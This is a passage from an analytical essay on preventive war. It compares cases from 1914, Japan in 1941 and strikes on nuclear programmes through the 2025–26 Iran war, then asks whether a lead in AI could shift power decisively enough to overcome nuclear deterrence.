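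This makes Copeland's claim difficult to prove. In his theory, a declining state may start a crisis hoping to reverse its decline without a major war. Until the last days, such a government would behave much like one that had already decided to fight. Mombauer's conclusion, that German leaders consciously risked war to improve a worsening position, fits either intention. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, Levy and Vasquez, 2014) reports that belief in full German responsibility is eroding.

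### Why several powers favoured the same year

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why every great power on the European continent saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. If Germany's chances were getting worse each year, its enemies' chances should have been improving, and those enemies should have wanted to wait.

Part of Snyder's answer is that France and Russia were militarily ready in 1914 and had promised each other unconditional support, but each feared having to face Germany without the other in a later crisis. They also expected that if they gave way, Germany and Austria would disarm Serbia, win over other Balkan states and gain control of Russia's trade route through the Turkish Straits.

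An invented example shows how both sides could prefer fighting immediately to waiting. Suppose France and Russia together have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war against Germany in 1914 and would have a 65 per cent chance in 1917. If their alliance had broken down by then, whichever of them had to fight would have only a 20 per cent chance. French and Russian leaders who saw a 60 per cent chance of the alliance lasting would put their odds in 1917 at 47 per cent (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 20), so they would rather fight in 1914. German leaders who were sure the alliance would last would expect their own odds to fall from 50 to 35 per cent, so they would also rather fight in 1914.

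In this example, waiting improves the French and Russian odds only if the alliance has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. Both sides can therefore favour war now only if they disagree about how reliable the alliance is. Snyder thinks the events of 1914 show the limits of rationalist explanations and of the bargaining theory of war. A bargaining theorist could reply that French and Russian leaders knew more about their own doubts than Germany did and had good reason to hide them.

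Copeland rejects the comparison between the two sides. In his view, France and Russia wanted either the status quo or a negotiated settlement, and they mobilised because they correctly expected war within days. That would make their motive closer to preemptive. Stephen Schuker adds that preventive thinking in those two countries was largely confined to soldiers, who had little political power.

Levy asks why Russia, if it was getting stronger, did not avoid a confrontation until its army was ready, but he leaves the question open. Zelikow suggests that Russia's recovery had made its leaders too confident. They had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another from 1908 to 1913 and thought they could now stand firm.

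Russia was growing stronger, but this may not have put Germany in danger of conquest. Suppose the two alliances were equally strong in 1914 and Russia supplied half of its side's strength. If nobody else grew, a 40 per cent increase in Russian power would make its alliance 20 per cent stronger than Germany and Austria. If an attacker needed to be 50 per cent stronger than the defender, neither side could conquer the other before or after the change.

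German generals saw a greater danger partly because they believed so strongly in attack. Van Evera (1984) records that their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, endorsed the principle that the offensive is the best defence. Snyder thinks all the continental powers would have done better on the defensive. Faith in the offensive is a reason why leaders who feared decline would have exaggerated the threat from Russia's growth, although that faith is often treated as a rival explanation for the war.

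### Japan in 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had joined an alliance with Germany and Italy. In July its troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could attack British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil and bought at least three quarters of those imports from the United States (Record 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*).

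Record argues that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, because he expected a complete embargo to provoke an attack on the East Indies. Dean Acheson at the State Department and officials at the Treasury turned the freeze into a complete embargo by refusing the permits that Japanese buyers needed. Roosevelt found out in August and did not reverse the decision. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War.

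Japanese officials gave different estimates of how long their oil would last. According to Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war. In September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned that the fuel stockpile would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo spoke of two years.

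The naval balance was also about to get worse for Japan. In late 1941, its warship tonnage was 70 per cent of America's. Record reports that Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, as the United States completed the ships that Congress had approved in 1940. Waiting a year would therefore have reduced Japan's relative tonnage only slightly, but on any of the estimates it would have used up at least half of the oil. Japan could not wait until late 1942 because of oil, and its leaders expected American shipbuilding to make later years worse still.

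To get its trade back, Japan would have had to withdraw from China and Indochina. Its leaders feared that the United States would then use the same pressure to demand that Japan also give up Manchuria and perhaps Korea. This was a commitment problem, because nothing would have stopped a stronger United States from asking for more. Some leaders were still willing to take the risk. In October the prime minister, Prince Konoye, urged Tojo, the war minister, to "give in for a time" over troops in China. Tojo refused, Konoye resigned, and Tojo replaced him as prime minister.

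### Why Japan attacked a stronger state

Levy notes that weaker states rarely choose preventive war against stronger ones, and he treats Japan as an important exception. Record puts American industrial capacity at ten times Japan's. In the Pacific, however, Japan was temporarily ahead, with ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' three at the time of Pearl Harbor.

Japanese leaders planned to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, fortify a ring of islands around them, and inflict such heavy losses that Americans would accept a settlement. Few were confident. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, promised to "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. Nagano expected a long war and had no practical way to prevent it. The army had never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy, and many officers believed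 Americans were too soft and divided to bear such losses.

Van Evera's account of windows fits Japan's decision closely. Copeland's original theory fits it less well, because he expected a state in a system of several great powers to start a major war only if it was militarily ahead of each rival. His later work on trade fits better, and he has explained Japan's decision by its fear of losing access to resources it badly needed.

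Japan was right that the balance of power was moving against it. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels, while Japan built 589. But a real decline creates a window of opportunity only if force can stop the decline, and Japan had no way to damage the American shipyards and factories that were causing its own.

Japanese leaders also assumed that they would have to fight the United States in any case. They concluded that attacking only British and Dutch colonies would almost certainly bring the Americans into the war. Army planners had at first favoured bypassing the Philippines to delay American entry, but the navy objected that American forces there could then cut Japan's supply lines. Record thinks Japan's leaders overlooked how hard it would have been for Roosevelt to persuade Congress to declare war if Japan had left American territory alone, although he also considers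 war probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Waiting looks more reasonable if war might have been avoidable.

Unlike Russia's growth before 1914, the American embargo that caused much of Japan's decline was a decision that the United States could have changed. It is therefore an obvious comparison for current American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China.

### Pride, reason and the fear of loss

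Many historians have called Japan's decision irrational. Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, disagrees. He argues that Japanese leaders spent months debating "two repugnant alternatives" and chose the one they disliked less. Record puts more weight on pride. Nagano said in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in, and that surrender would also destroy the nation's spirit.

Another explanation is that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. Levy cites Japan's attack as a good example of a risky decision driven by expected decline. He adds that people discount future losses less than future gains, so a distant decline may matter a great deal to them.

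Suppose a government's empire is worth 100. If it accepts its rival's terms, it will lose 60 for certain. If it goes to war, it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 70 per cent chance of losing everything, an average loss of 70. A leader who wants to minimise the average loss will accept the terms.

Now suppose that each further loss hurts less than the one before, so that a loss of *x* feels as bad as √*x*. The certain loss feels like √60, or about 7.7, and the war feels like 0.7 × √100, or 7. The leader therefore fights, although war has the larger average loss. A leader who compared average losses would need at least a 40 per cent chance of winning to choose war, but this one needs only about 23 per cent.

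The choice also depends on what the leader compares the outcomes with. If a leader thinks of the empire as already lost, the same terms look like a certain gain of 40 and the war like a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100. Valuing gains by their square roots in the same way, the leader prefers the terms, at about 6.3 to 3. This effect of the comparison may partly explain why Tojo found it so hard to give up conquests in China that Japan had not held five years earlier.

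Fear of loss is difficult to separate from the other explanations. If giving in had meant losing 80 instead of 60, even a leader who compared average outcomes would have fought with a 30 per cent chance of winning. To show that loss aversion mattered, a historian would need evidence that Japanese leaders turned down terms they considered better than a probable defeat. Konoye's proposal comes closest, but Tojo may have believed that one concession would lead to many more.

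### The Rhineland in 1936

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany bordering France and Belgium where treaties banned German troops. Britain and France did not use force to remove them. Three years later the two countries went to war with a much better armed Germany, and many people have since argued that they should have fought in 1936.

Van Evera's theory would predict an attack on Germany, which was gaining fast and had already broken its agreements. Copeland expects only tougher policies or a crisis when a swing in power is temporary. Germany's advantage fit that description, because Britain and France together had more industry and could hope to reverse it by rearming. But Britain continued to appease Germany.

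Levy argues that British leaders held back from preventive war because they expected Germany's lead to be temporary. Silverstone argues instead that they feared an unstable peace even after a victory, and adds that British and French leaders worried that their own citizens would not unite behind such a war. Levy finds Silverstone's argument important but wants more evidence for it. The two explanations imply different behavior in other cases. A government waiting to catch up may fight if it learns that it cannot, while one that expects a preventive war to leave an unstable peace may still refuse.

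Of the four cases, this one is the strongest candidate for a real window, because Germany was getting stronger and Hitler did use that strength for conquest. But it is uncertain what force would have achieved. Driving German troops out of the Rhineland would not by itself have removed Hitler or kept Germany disarmed. British and French leaders also had to judge Hitler's intentions without knowing what would happen in 1939.

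### Britain and the United States around 1900

Britain mostly gave way to the United States as American power grew. It accepted arbitration of Venezuela's border with British Guiana after the United States demanded it in 1895. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America. It also reduced the number of its possible enemies by allying with Japan in 1902 and settling colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

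In the same years Britain treated Germany's rise very differently, responding to the new German navy with an arms race. Britain's relative decline therefore cannot explain its policy by itself. The United States was the larger rising power, but Germany was close by and building a fleet that could threaten British waters.

None of the main theories clearly predicts a war between Britain and the United States. Power transition theory predicts peace because the United States was fairly satisfied with the existing order. Copeland's theory predicts peace because Britain had no commanding military lead over the other great powers. In bargaining theory, peace was possible because Britain could make small concessions as American power grew, none of which exposed Britain itself to attack. Shared language and political institutions could also explain why British leaders trusted the United States. Because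 all these explanations lead to the same result, this case can't be used to tell which is right.

The American rise was large and lasting, but Britain had no real window of opportunity or vulnerability. It had little prospect of reversing the growth of such a large country by force, and little reason to expect an American attack on the British Isles.

### How declining powers usually respond

According to *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011), Britain's restraint was common. The paper compares eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power dropped at least one place in the ranking by share of world production and stayed there for five years or more, to see how often such states chose retrenchment. Retrenchment means reducing commitments to match a smaller share of power. A state can do this by cutting military spending, relying more on allies or staying out of disputes.

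*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a summary published by International Security, reports that between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen declining states retrenched, and that war broke out near the change in ranking in one to four cases. The numbers are ranges because some cases are hard to classify. Declining states were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Over five years they cut their military personnel by 0.8 per cent, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. States in large declines also signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average.

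Six of the fifteen declining great powers that retrenched later regained their rank, compared with none of the three that did not retrench. With only three states in the second group, the difference could easily be luck. If each of them had the same 40 per cent chance of recovery, the chance that none would recover is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent.

MacDonald and Parent also found that states retrenched more when they declined faster, but Levy and Powell expect fast power shifts to make preventive war more likely. These claims may not conflict, because MacDonald and Parent measured economic output, which seldom changes as quickly as the military balance. Two economies of nearly equal size can also swap ranks after a very small shift in their relative strength, which would give neither state much reason to fight.

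Measuring decline by output also leaves out some cases. Zelikow points out that Germany's decline before 1914 is missing because its economy had not lost its place in the ranking. The later book version, which has sixteen cases, also counts no declines for the United States or for China, even during the famine of 1958–62. Zelikow would prefer to study periods in which governments believed they were declining and debated what to do. He thinks the results would still support MacDonald and Parent's main argument, even if this tripled the number of cases. But the additional cases would include some aggressive states. China, for example, became more hostile to the Soviet Union and attacked India during or just after the famine, although it later responded to the damage of the Cultural Revolution by improving relations with the United States.

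A study of completed changes in rank can also miss preventive wars, because a state that fears being overtaken will try to fight beforehand, and if it wins, the change may never happen. The low number of wars in the study is therefore good evidence about states that have been overtaken, but weaker evidence about states that still hope to prevent it.

### Why famous wars exaggerate the danger

Choosing cases because they ended in war creates a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose forty great powers faced decline and eight went to war over it. If historians study all eight wars but notice only a quarter of the thirty-two peaceful declines, half of their sixteen cases will be wars, although the true rate was one in five.

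The same selection can make leaders' fears look like better evidence than they are. Riezler's diary and Nagano's warnings are striking because war followed. If the United States had attacked the Soviet Union in 1954, historians would probably explain the war by quoting Eisenhower's question about a duty to future generations.

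## Attacks on nuclear programmes, made and rejected

A nuclear programme can change the balance of power between two states within a few years, and it depends on plants that a rival can bomb. Governments have considered destroying such programmes since the Second World War. Their decisions are the closest precedent for attacking a technology before it changes the balance of power.

A first nuclear weapon may barely improve a state's chance of winning a conventional war, but it greatly increases the risk to an attacker. Suppose the attacker would lose a few dozen lives in a raid before its rival has a bomb. Once the rival has one, even a 5 per cent chance that it will destroy a city of a million people means an expected loss of 50,000 lives. A leader who would accept the first risk may refuse the second, so the window for a strike can close suddenly.

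The window for attack can also close before the first weapon is ready. Bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material, and a state that fears attack can bury its plants or build more of them. But the window may stay open after the first weapon is built, because a few bombs that cannot reach the attacker's cities may not deter an attack. American officials kept discussing preventive war for several years after the first Soviet test.

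### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would not let any country it did not fully trust make such weapons. He wrote that it would destroy that country's capacity to build them first, but no president adopted the idea.

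One reason was that an attack might not have worked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered heavily in a war that the United States had chosen to start.

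American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks.

Preventive war had more open supporters after the test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

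NSC 68, a secret US policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that an attack would probably not make the Soviet Union give in and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Because it gave both reasons, the paper does not show whether the moral objection alone would have been enough to rule out an attack.

The debate under Eisenhower is more revealing because the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons by 1953. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. That summer Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. He later approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war. The window of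 opportunity was probably larger by then than during the American nuclear monopoly, but Eisenhower still thought using it would leave the United States worse off.

### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. Kennedy's government discussed options that included attacking Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

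In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a Chinese bomb would change much less than Kennedy had feared. China would have a small force that it could not use without inviting a devastating reply, so he thought the United States had no need to run great risks to stop it from getting the bomb. He added that a successful raid would delay the programme by only a few years, and that American intelligence might have missed important sites.

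This last doubt was justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and were watching what they took to be a plutonium reactor at Baotou. The device China tested in October 1964 used enriched uranium from a different plant, so destroying Baotou alone would not have prevented the test.

In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they would consider hitting the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason. They also agreed to sound out the Soviet ambassador about joint action, but he treated a Chinese bomb as something the United States and the Soviet Union would have to accept.

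Kennedy and Robert Johnson agreed that China was about to acquire nuclear weapons but disagreed about what it would do afterwards. For a government that thinks it sees a window of vulnerability, the second question is often harder to answer.

### The Israeli raids of 1981 and 2007

France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad. It was officially a civilian reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear sites, inspected it. Iranian aircraft damaged it slightly in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981.

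Fuhrmann links Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor to Iraq's part in the 1948 and 1973 wars against Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The Israeli government also argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because a later attack could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and did not retaliate.

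In 2007 Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily, but expected a severe backlash if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning or a publicly stated reason. Israel carried out the attack itself that September. Few governments condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate.

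In both countries, Israel had a single crucial building to destroy. Writing before the strikes on Iran, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If an air force has a 90 per cent chance of destroying any one site, and the results at different sites are independent, its chance of destroying all six is only 53 per cent. A secret facility would lower the chance of complete success further.

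### Iraq in 2003 and the claim about democracies

In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's analysts disagreed. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

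American leaders in 2003 were therefore acting on a window that did not exist, partly because the United States had earlier underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. During the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft missed some nuclear sites because the United States did not know about them, and inspectors later found a much larger programme than Western governments had expected. After that, a lack of evidence did little to reassure American officials, as the model of hidden build-ups would predict.

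The invasion is also a problem for Randall Schweller's claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars, especially against states of similar strength. Levy cites the strategist Bernard Brodie in support of the weaker claim that democracies are only less likely to fight such wars. Brodie wrote in 1959 that Americans would support bold military action only when very angry or very frightened, and that a rise in an enemy's capability would not frighten them enough. Levy adds, based on Scott Silverstone's work, that American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time.

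The attacks of 11 September 2001 left many Americans angry and frightened. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main argument for war in 1991, and even more so in 2003. If elected leaders need a frightened public before they can fight a preventive war, they may have reason to exaggerate the danger.

Schweller's claim holds up better if limited to rivals of similar strength, which excludes Iraq because it was far weaker than the United States. American restraint towards the Soviet Union fits this version, but autocracies have held back too. The Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969 but did not attack. Attacking a strong rival is dangerous for any government, so these cases cannot show how much of the restraint came from democracy.

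### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States had used cyberattacks against Iran's programme for years, and Israel had killed Iranian nuclear scientists. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the attacks lasted until 24 June, and the agency stopped its inspections in Iran because of them.

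Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian uranium enrichment plants known to be working at the time. Iranian officials later said that the damage had stopped enrichment.

Iran's existing stock of enriched uranium, however, probably survived the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the attack. Weapons grade is about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enriching natural uranium to that level is already done at 60 per cent. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock could supply about ten.

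Inspectors know less about the programme than they did before the bombing. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in March that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

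After their strikes in 2025, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026, during talks about its nuclear programme. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear sites again. Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, explains that President Trump's aims included destroying Iran's missiles and making sure it could never have a nuclear weapon. Trump also spoke of changing the regime, so the nuclear programme was only one of several reasons for the war. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive, but stopping Iran from ever building a bomb is a preventive aim, and Iran denied that it had been about to attack the United States.

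Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and American allies in the Gulf, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In June, Iran and the United States published an agreement in which Iran promised to dilute its enriched uranium and could sell oil again (Al-Monitor, *Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under accord with US*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed three weeks later. In July, American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (*US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026).

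By late November 2026 the high-enriched uranium was still unaccounted for, and inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran was refusing to send its uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The conflict had not ended by 3 December, by which time an American naval blockade had turned away 163 commercial ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

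### When states attack or consider attacking

Famous raids, like famous wars, are a poor guide to how often governments use force. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) partly addresses this problem by covering both attacks and serious plans for attacks from 1941 to 2000. It includes only programmes in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

In his separate historical survey, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities of such states since 1941. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. These include the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s. He also describes seven pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other but held back, not counting Iran, where an attack was still under debate at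 the time. India, for example, planned several times in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi once called off a raid she had approved.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack another state's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two have fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverge, or if the other state is highly autocratic. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although the two countries were on bad terms and Algeria may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks Israel refrained partly because the two had never fought a major war against each other.

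Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.845 for past conflict in their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same numbers in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Rerunning the analysis also does not test whether the original list of cases is complete. Governments that open their archives will seem to have considered more attacks than those that keep them closed.

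More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. Yet Fuhrmann's own survey includes governments that held back for these reasons. American officials judged the likely consequences of military action against China, and against North Korea in 1994, too severe, and Indian leaders feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. Both findings can be right, because attacks are rare enough that a statistical test can easily miss a factor that decided a few cases. States also tend to consider attacking the rivals they fear most, and those rivals are often the best able to retaliate.

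### Whether strikes delay a programme or spur it

A strike destroys equipment, but it may also persuade the target state to work harder. Suppose a programme has *r* years of work left at its present pace, and a strike destroys *d* years' worth. If the state then works *s* times as fast, it will finish in (*r* + *d*)/*s* years. The strike delays the programme only if *s* is less than (*r* + *d*)/*r*.

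If a strike destroys four years' work when a state is eight years from finishing its programme, the state can still finish on time by working one and a half times as fast. If it were two years from finishing, it would have to work three times as fast. An early strike is therefore easier to undo, though it may also be easier to carry out, because the programme has fewer sites and less protection. A later strike may destroy less than it seems to, because bombs leave most of the engineers' knowledge intact.

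The raid on Osirak is the main case for the view that strikes can spur a nuclear programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq was drifting towards a weapons option before 1981 but had no firm plan to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme based on enriching uranium, with far more money and staff, and by 1991 it was close to success. Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq to give up the plutonium route for a slower one, and that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The disagreement depends mostly on whether Iraq could have made enough plutonium in a reactor that French technicians and inspectors were watching. That would have been difficult, so the evidence that the raid spurred the programme is stronger than the evidence that it caused a long delay.

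The 1991 war ended Iraq's programme, but bombing was only part of the reason. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors spent years finding and destroying what the aircraft had missed. Few other attackers have had that kind of access.

Syria is the best evidence that a raid can work, because it never rebuilt the reactor. But it had depended heavily on North Korean help, and a civil war began four years after the raid, so it was much less able than Iraq to start again.

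Iran falls somewhere in between. The strikes probably added years to the time it would need to rebuild enrichment on its earlier scale. But a state that already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent may need only a small, hidden plant to make enough for a few bombs. In February 2026 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, but it could not check the places where such work would be most likely. The attacks may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build one. Eighteen months is too short to tell whether the damage or the motive will matter more.

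Levy points out that strikes could frighten some other governments out of starting a nuclear programme and persuade others to arm, and that researchers had not studied when each happens. Osirak and Iran's main enrichment plants were under international inspection when attackers bombed them, so other governments may conclude that inspections offer little protection.

### Which states have been attacked

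| Target | Possible attacker | How the target could hit back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | United States | Overrun much of Western Europe; atomic bombs from 1949 | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Fight a large war in Asia | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Very large army, small nuclear force | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Very little while fighting Iran | Reactor destroyed |
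| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Shell Seoul | Diplomatic agreement |
| Iraq, 2003 | United States | Very little | Invasion |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Missiles, which it did not use | Reactor destroyed |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Israel and the United States | Missiles, drones and closing the Strait of Hormuz | Repeated attacks |

Governments have attacked weaker states without nuclear weapons, but have held back from attacking states that could do unacceptable harm to them or their allies. Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding about retaliation is compatible with this, because their study excluded targets that already had nuclear weapons. Americans in the 1950s and Soviet leaders in 1969 considered preventive strikes on nuclear-armed states, which Kenneth Waltz said were hard to imagine, but neither government carried one out. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in 1991, but it was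 already under heavy attack from an American-led coalition.

The threat of non-nuclear retaliation has a mixed record as a deterrent. The threat to Seoul helped protect North Korea in 1994. Analysts had warned for years that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, but that threat did not prevent the war of 2026. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no state has attacked its nuclear sites since. A government that fears a strike could reasonably conclude from this record that it should finish a weapon quickly and in secret, which would give its rivals more reason to attack early.

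## How large, fast and lasting a power shift AI could bring

Levy expects preventive war to be more tempting when the coming power shift is large, fast and permanent. A lead in AI might have only some of these features. Governments have known since 1945 what a rival's first nuclear weapon can do, but a leader who fears a rival's large lead in AI has to rely on theory and early evidence, because nobody has yet seen what such a lead would do.

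### How AI could make a state stronger

A country's population and wealth have long limited how much it can produce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI agents to loosen that limit by doing the work of skilled employees. A country's strength would then depend on how capable its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run that AI.

Faster growth would probably shift power slowly at first. Suppose two states have equal economies and AI lets one grow ten percentage points a year faster. After ten years, the faster-growing state would have about 72 per cent of their combined output, but its share would rise by only 2.4 points in the first year. If a state's chance of winning a war equalled its share of output, this shift would be too slow to cause a war in the earlier bargaining example. Starting from even odds, the declining state would fight only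 if its chance of winning was going to fall by more than about 6.7 points within a year. For growth alone to do that, one economy would have to grow about 31 percentage points faster than the other. Leaders who care a lot about the distant future might still fear the slower shift.

New weapons could change the balance of power sooner. An AI system that found flaws in a rival's military networks might be useful almost at once, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Patell and Guest explain that AI that speeds up AI research could also turn a small lead into a much larger one. Such a lead would speed up economic growth and weapons design.

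### The case for a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's infrastructure or outfight its army, but would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat too, and only this level would give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

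They suggest AI might bring one about by revealing where submarines are hiding, tracking every mobile missile launcher, or enabling a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They also expect superintelligence to speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon may be one nobody has thought of yet.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a large enough lead that it could give up part of that lead to make AI safe, and then oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could either intimidate China into accepting this regime or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. His plan therefore depends on whether AI can overcome a nuclear deterrent.

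### Fearon's case against it

Fearon thinks it cannot, and explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not forced it to stop developing its own.

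Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI could make a country much richer and its army better without making it more willing to risk losing its cities.

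To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces in one attack or stop nearly all the weapons its rival could launch in return.

A disarming attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. AI could help find them, but thousands of sensors, missiles and people would still have to work as planned, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 200 is then 13 per cent. If AI raised the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all would rise to 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one survives.

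The rival would also respond. If it doubled its weapons to 400, the attacker's chance of complete success would fall from 82 to 67 per cent. Fearon adds that the rival could use decoys, hide weapons on the seabed or in the attacker's own country, or move its missile submarines into large lakes. He draws on Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough to find every target.

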